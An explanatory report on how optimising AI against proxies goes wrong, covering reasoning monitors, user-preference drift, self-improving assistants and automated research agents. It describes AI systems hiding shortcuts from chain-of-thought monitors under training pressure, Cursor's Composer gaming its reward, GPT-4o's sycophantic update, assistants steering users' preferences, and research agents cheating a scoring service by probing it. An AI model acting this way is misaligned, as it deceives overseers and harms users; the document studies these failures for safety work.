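Reviewers can also read the reasoning a model writes while it works on a problem. This reasoning often mentions shortcuts openly, and monitors that read it catch more reward hacking than those that see only actions and results. A natural response is to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, shows what this penalty can do. It describes a small training run, unconnected with any released model, in which the training put pressure on the written reasoning. During the run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while solutions with the marks of a shortcut became 26% more common. In a comparable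 run without this pressure on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused them to decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's wider approach to that model's safety.

If those marks track the true number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start grew to 126 by the end. Shortcuts that were openly mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. A reviewer who counted only mentions would have reported a 10% drop in shortcuts.

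Bayes' rule shows how much the signal weakened. When a reviewer finds no mention of a shortcut,

$$\text{odds of a shortcut afterwards} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{no mention} \mid \text{shortcut})}{P(\text{no mention} \mid \text{no shortcut})}$$

Suppose the model takes a shortcut on one task in ten and never mentions one it didn't take. Clean reasoning would lower the probability of a shortcut from 10% to 1.2% at the start of the run, but only to 3.9% at the end. It would still be evidence against a shortcut, but about a third as strong. If the pressure continued until the model never mentioned its shortcuts, the reviewer would learn nothing from clean reasoning about whether it had taken one.

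The same thing happens to any sign of trouble that affects which variants survive. Penalising the sign reduces misbehaviour somewhat by removing the variants that show it, but leaves those whose misbehaviour goes undetected.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, puts the argument in terms of incentives. Suppose an agent earns $g$ extra reward for breaking a rule and loses $L$ if a monitor catches it, which happens with probability $p$. Breaking the rule pays whenever

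$$g > pL$$

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 5, the agent profits from breaking the rule if the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. A larger penalty or a better monitor changes the threshold, but the agent then gains more by learning to avoid detection. Baum concludes that further training can make such an agent less safe, and that with a sound method it should make the agent safer. The argument is about what optimisation rewards, so it doesn't establish how quickly a particular model will find these strategies. In the booking experiment, the model found them within a few rounds.

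Ines gives her assistant only a few bits of feedback a month, so it has little chance to learn from her how to get past her review. The judge gives it far more feedback, because it scores 240 variants a month by predicting her ratings, and every winner has in effect passed a simulated review. Rating the same kind of summaries herself is therefore the least informative thing she can do at a checkpoint. She would learn more from a check that never affects selection, such as asking the school whether her replies still make sense. Once she trains the assistant on the school's answers, it can optimise for those too, so she should keep some of them back.

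### When the assistant improves and the user changes

User satisfaction is also a poor warning signal of drift. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) describes how an assistant can start relying less on what the user has just said and more on what it has inferred from their history. The user may enjoy this because the assistant seems to understand them better.

In Yao's example, an exhausted employee tells an assistant several times that they don't want to write a report that night. The assistant knows the employee is afraid of losing their job. It treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write the report, and eventually persuades them to write it. The employee finishes in half an hour, feels proud, and trusts the assistant more. The example is hard to classify because the employee may be better off. The paper offers a framework and no experiments,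 so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The same difficulty arose with Bob, who came to like conspiracy theories once a system had exposed him to them. Let $\theta_t$ be the person's state of mind at time $t$, including whatever affects how they evaluate things, and let $R_{\theta}$ be the reward function that goes with it. Carroll and colleagues write the two ways of scoring his case as:

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

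Here $s_t$ is the state of the world and $a_t$ is the AI's action. The first goal uses the person's preferences at each moment, and the second uses only their initial ones.

Suppose Ines rates an evening client call at −3. After five such calls she gets used to them and rates each further one at +1. Over thirty nights, a call every evening totals −15 + 25 = +10 by her ratings at the time, so an assistant pursuing the first goal would book them all. By her January preferences, the same calls total −90. The first total turns positive only after twenty nights, so an assistant that planned just two weeks ahead would book none. Planning less far ahead doesn't always solve the problem, however. Carroll and colleagues find that, under weak conditions, long horizons create incentives to influence people, but that shortening them can create other kinds of incentives.

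The second goal would protect her from the client calls, but it can also preserve a mistake, as Bob's case showed. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns what its user wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then keeps encouraging those patterns. In a third example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later orders fast food. Many people would want the assistant to honor her earlier request, at least for a while.

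No formula can sort these cases, because the same numbers can describe different situations. If the evening calls were language lessons that Ines hated for a week and then enjoyed, her ratings would be identical, but she might be grateful for the push. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the same influence seem welcome or sinister.

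### Why regular retraining may not help

One compromise is to update the judge at every checkpoint. During the month, the assistant would follow the preferences Ines had at the last review, and then it would learn her new ones. It would no longer be serving preferences that are a year old. It would also gain nothing directly from changing her tastes within the month, since her new tastes wouldn't affect the judge's scores until the next review.

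But the assistant can still change her by accident, and each review then makes the change the new standard. Suppose she takes two evening calls a week and doesn't object to an increase of up to 10% over what she is used to. If the assistant books up to that limit each month, she will be taking more than six a week after a year. At every review, the judge correctly reports that she is content with the month's small increase. A comparison with the start of the year would show that she has lost nearly all her free evenings.

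Retraining can also bring back the incentive to influence users. If the system keeps versions partly because their users rate them well in later months, it favours versions that made their users easier to please, even if none of them planned to. The experiments by Williams and colleagues had a similar structure, with new ratings and training every round. In one setting, a simulated user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they tried and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic, but it shows that new feedback can teach a model to influence the person who gives it.

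Fresh feedback reduced over-optimisation in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but that feedback came from a fixed gold model that the language model couldn't influence, and Ines's preferences aren't fixed in that way.

### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran argue that alignment should concern how an AI influences the development of people's preferences, rather than the search for a correct set of preferences to serve. They treat preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. An AI's actions can affect each layer, so a designer should consider how the person and the AI are changing together. They want changes in a person's values to stay coherent, rest on accurate beliefs, be free of manipulation, leave the person more capable, and have the person's endorsement on reflection.

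For Ines, the layers help explain what a monthly total doesn't show. The evening calls might satisfy her momentary wish to please the client and her practical goal of earning more, while weakening her idea of herself as someone with a life outside work. Asking which of these three changed, and how, is more useful than asking whether she likes the assistant.

The proposal leaves some of the difficulties that Carroll and colleagues raise unresolved. Influence can lead people to endorse a change even on reflection, and ruling out manipulation requires someone who can tell it from help. Somebody also has to decide how much change is too much. Kanwal and Tran's own evidence adds a practical problem, because asking people about their preferences can alter them. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. An assistant that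 writes the questions for its own review could therefore influence the answers without saying anything false.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change, and usually do so in acceptable ways, without a theory of which wishes count. An assistant might likewise aim for influence that its user finds acceptable, even if nobody can prove it optimal.

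Ines could start in January by listing the changes in her life she would want to hear about, such as losing more than two evenings a week to work, and keeping the list where the assistant can't edit it. She may outgrow some of the entries, so when a listed change happens, someone should ask her about it, preferably someone other than the assistant, before the assistant treats her new habits as what she wants.

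## What deployed systems and developers' own practice show

No publicly documented product appears to run Ines's full loop, in which an AI infers one person's preferences, uses them to pick its own successor, and checks in with that person only periodically. Several products do part of this, and AI developers increasingly let their models write and judge the code behind later models. Unlike most of the experiments, these cases involve real users, but most of the information about them comes from the companies themselves.

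### Assistants that rewrite themselves

The closest product to an AI that chooses its own successor is Hermes Agent, a personal assistant from the AI company Nous Research. The company describes it in *Hermes Agent* as creating skills (saved procedures) from experience, improving them during use and building a model of its user over many sessions. Morishige (2026), in *I tried reading Hermes Agent's self-improving from the code*, found that it saves successful procedures for reuse but doesn't retrain the underlying model.

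About every ten turns, a background copy of the Hermes agent reviews recent work and may rewrite any skill it learns from, including one the user wrote by hand. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, users can review these edits before they take effect only if they turn on an approval setting. A log records each change, and users can undo one change without affecting the others. Hermes keeps the history Ines would need to trace a fault, but by default it doesn't require her to look at it.

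A weekly clean-up archives skills that the agent created and hasn't used for a set period. Use is only a proxy for usefulness, so the clean-up could archive a skill that Ines needs once a year for her tax return. She could restore it if she noticed it was missing.

Hermes edits its skills without ranking different versions of itself. dsebastien's *Hermes Agent Self Evolution* describes a companion tool that does rank versions. It tests modified prompts and code against records of past sessions, then submits the best ones for a person to approve. The investor Tunguz has a home-built assistant whose schedule is closer to that of Ines's assistant. Overnight it reviews the day's log, decides which skills to add or convert into ordinary code, rewrites its skill library and restarts. A hobbyist could probably assemble the full loop from parts like these, so the lack of a documented example is only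 weak evidence that nobody runs one.

### A coding model that learns from its users every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, selects on users' reactions much faster than Ines's assistant does. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe its method in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from real use of its coding model, Composer, turns users' responses into rewards, and uses those to adjust the model's weights. If the new version passes a set of tests, Cursor releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, which allows up to 144 versions in thirty days.

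Cursor also runs A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time, providing a control group, which most deployed cases lack. In tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An earlier Cursor model, which suggests code as people type, made 21% fewer suggestions after similar training, while the share that users accepted rose by 28%. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users doing the same work would accept about as many suggestions as before and reject far fewer.

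Composer also learned two ways to cheat in training. Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer then learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less, and they changed the reward.

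The second case reverses the risk for Ines, whose dislike of interruptions favours variants that ask too little. In both cases the score reflects the downside of only one of the two choices, so a variant that asks more questions is not necessarily more careful.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users, because people who want working code notice when they don't get it, so each hack works as a bug report. This is plausible for code that fails, but people are less likely to report a change they enjoy. Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true, but designing such a reward is hard.

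Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, feedback will arrive less often but be more informative, because the user will be judging a finished result. Ines could likewise tell her assistant more after a trip than when she approves the booking. But Cursor's signal is noisy, so it needs large batches of data to make progress. It can pool data from many users, whereas Ines's assistant has only her.

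### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with people too much. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that the updated model celebrated hunger when a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations.

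OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two explanations. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

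A reward can have this effect even if it is usually right. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and user ratings score it 2 points above. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall, and training discourages flattery. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training encourages flattery, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

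OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

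The A/B tests were a weak check on the new reward because they used some of the same evidence as the reward did. OpenAI usually measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in such tests, so a model that had learned to earn good ratings would tend to do well. The testers were useful because they could object to things the A/B tests didn't measure.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

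In this case a proxy failed, and OpenAI corrected the problem quickly because it had kept the old version, staff could overrule the favourable scores, and many people were using the model. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one user in 10,000 had noticed the change, that would have been 50,000 people. Ines's assistant has one user, who may enjoy being agreed with. If it became sycophantic on the first night, 29 further selections could build on that version before her review.

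Returning to the old version shows that the update as a whole caused the problem, but not which change was responsible. With three changes, a full test would require eight versions of the model, one for each combination. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but Carroll and colleagues' work on changing preferences suggests that a longer horizon can also reward a system for changing what satisfies its users. OpenAI later addressed the problem more directly by promising to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, which lets human judgement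 override the score.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies often rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies or time spent on a post. They treat engagement as a sign of what people want, though unlike a thumbs-up, it may not express an opinion. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well Twitter's ranking matched users' stated preferences.

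In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. This design compares two feeds for the same person on the same day and separates the algorithm's influence from the user's choice of whom to follow.

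The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked their feed. A judge that learned from time spent would therefore count the ranking as a success, even though users said they wanted its political tweets less. The small positive figure for all tweets shows that engagement contains some information about what people want, but also that an average can hide a loss in one area.

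Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side, but hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced this hostility without showing people more of their own side. Asking people what they want therefore helps, but a designer may still have to add a standard that their answers leave out.

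Each person's third feed drew on only about twenty tweets, and the engagement algorithm had picked around half of them, so the choice was limited. The study also covers a single moment, so it shows a gap between a proxy and stated preferences but not whether the gap grows. Even the comparison feed may have changed over time, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm shows them.

In a later two-month experiment, researchers at Northwestern University (2026) compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post unusually often. They analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants weekly. The redesigned feed reduced exposure to toxic content without reducing people's enjoyment, so correcting for what a score leaves out doesn't necessarily make the product less pleasant.

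### How much of its own development AI does

AI developers are closer to having an AI choose its own successor, because their models help to improve the next model. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

Claude also judges much of this work. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they take effect. In a retrospective test, such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's claude.ai website. Another Claude judge decides whether coding sessions succeeded. By its count, success on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic notes that changes in the mix of work can affect these rates. A more lenient judge could also raise them,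 though Anthropic's staff had to correct Claude less often over the past year.

Anthropic tested Claude's research judgement on 129 real sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A second Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If these rates hold generally, Claude's suggestions would be preferred more than half the time only if more than about 68% of researchers' decisions were wrong turns. The second test shows that the judge doesn't simply favour Claude, but it can't rule out a smaller bias.

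People at Anthropic still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. But they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so human review has become a bottleneck. This gives the company a reason to hand more of the review to Claude.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, let its M2.7 model spend more than 100 rounds changing the software around a programming model, testing each change and deciding for itself whether to keep it. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal tests. Raschka cautions in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that the company gives too little detail for anyone else to reproduce the result. The score measured programming performance, so M2.7 did not have to infer anyone's preferences.

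Anthropic also warns that if AI builds its successors without people, the rare misalignment in today's models could compound, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. It considers the opposite possible too, with well-aligned models solving problems that people haven't, or choosing to stop. These futures roughly correspond to an $a$ above 1 and an $a$ below 1 in the earlier recurrence. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build the tools needed to tell which future they are in. The warning is a forecast, and Anthropic doesn't support it with measurements of how misalignment changes from one Claude to the next.

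Companies also choose what to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that Anthropic's report appeared while the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Evidence of rapid progress can attract investors even when it comes with a warning. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), OpenAI said in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. OpenAI's handling of the GPT-4o episode shows how much disclosure can vary. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, welcomed the company's second explanation after criticising the first as "relatively thin". Even a fully open company can report only the drift it notices, so public records will contain more sudden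 failures than slow ones.

### Research agents that pursue a fixed score

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment in which AI did nearly all the research but people set the goal. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, which resembles people supervising an AI more capable than they are. If $w$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $c$ is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers, and $s$ is what it achieves with the new method, the score is

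$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

Two human researchers spent seven days adapting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the strong model's ceiling. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. For example, if the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, the researchers would have raised the strong model's accuracy to about 65%, and the copies of Claude would have raised it to about 79%.

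The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, two areas they had not worked on. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The agents had partly learned to exploit features specific to the models and data they were given.

The agents in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* also cheated. The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' workspace and let them submit predictions to a separate scoring service. Agents discovered that they could learn a correct answer by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. On the programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked instead of using the weak teacher. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks,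 and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

Limiting the agents' feedback did little to stop the cheating. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that a cap on submissions suppressed it only when set at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully but relied on the same tricks. Sparse feedback therefore doesn't stop a capable system from exploiting the feedback it gets, and Ines's assistant gets far more feedback from its judge than from her.

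By August 2026, Anthropic had brought this work closer to having an AI choose its successor. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on the safety tests, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

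People chose the tests, and the rules forbade Claude to copy its own alignment directly into the other model. One AI monitor read each method before Claude ran it. Another checked about 1,600 records from the wider study for cheating and found attempts in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because the monitored model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but it doubts this will always be true.

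The result is evidence that a weaker model can improve a stronger one by standards that people have chosen. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests are only proxies for misalignment in real use and that it didn't check whether the gains last through extensive further training. That check matters here because an improvement has to persist through later choices of successor. Anthropic also says it might eventually want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

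### The case for improving AI together with people

Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers should build AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors. They expect this to produce discoveries faster than leaving AI to work alone, because people and AI currently have complementary skills. They also expect it to be safer, because people can see what is happening and redirect it at each step. A fully autonomous system might pursue a version of "solving AI" that ignores what people need.

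Their position paper contains no experiment. Its claim about speed has become harder to defend for problems with a clear score, since the April agents did far better than the two researchers, and did worse when people prescribed the agents' steps. Its argument about safety is easier to defend, because people had to design the score, find the cheating and discover that the best method gained almost nothing in production. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to shift from producing ideas to designing evaluations.

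Keeping people involved in every step also takes more of their time as AI speeds up, as Anthropic's backlog of code review shows. Weston and Foerster's list of shared tasks includes defining goals and building tests as well as carrying out the work, which suggests that people could focus their limited time on the goals and tests. Ines can't help with all 240 variants a month, but she could use part of her hour to decide what the judge should count as a failure. That decision would guide the next thirty nights of selection, while correcting one booking mostly fixes that booking.
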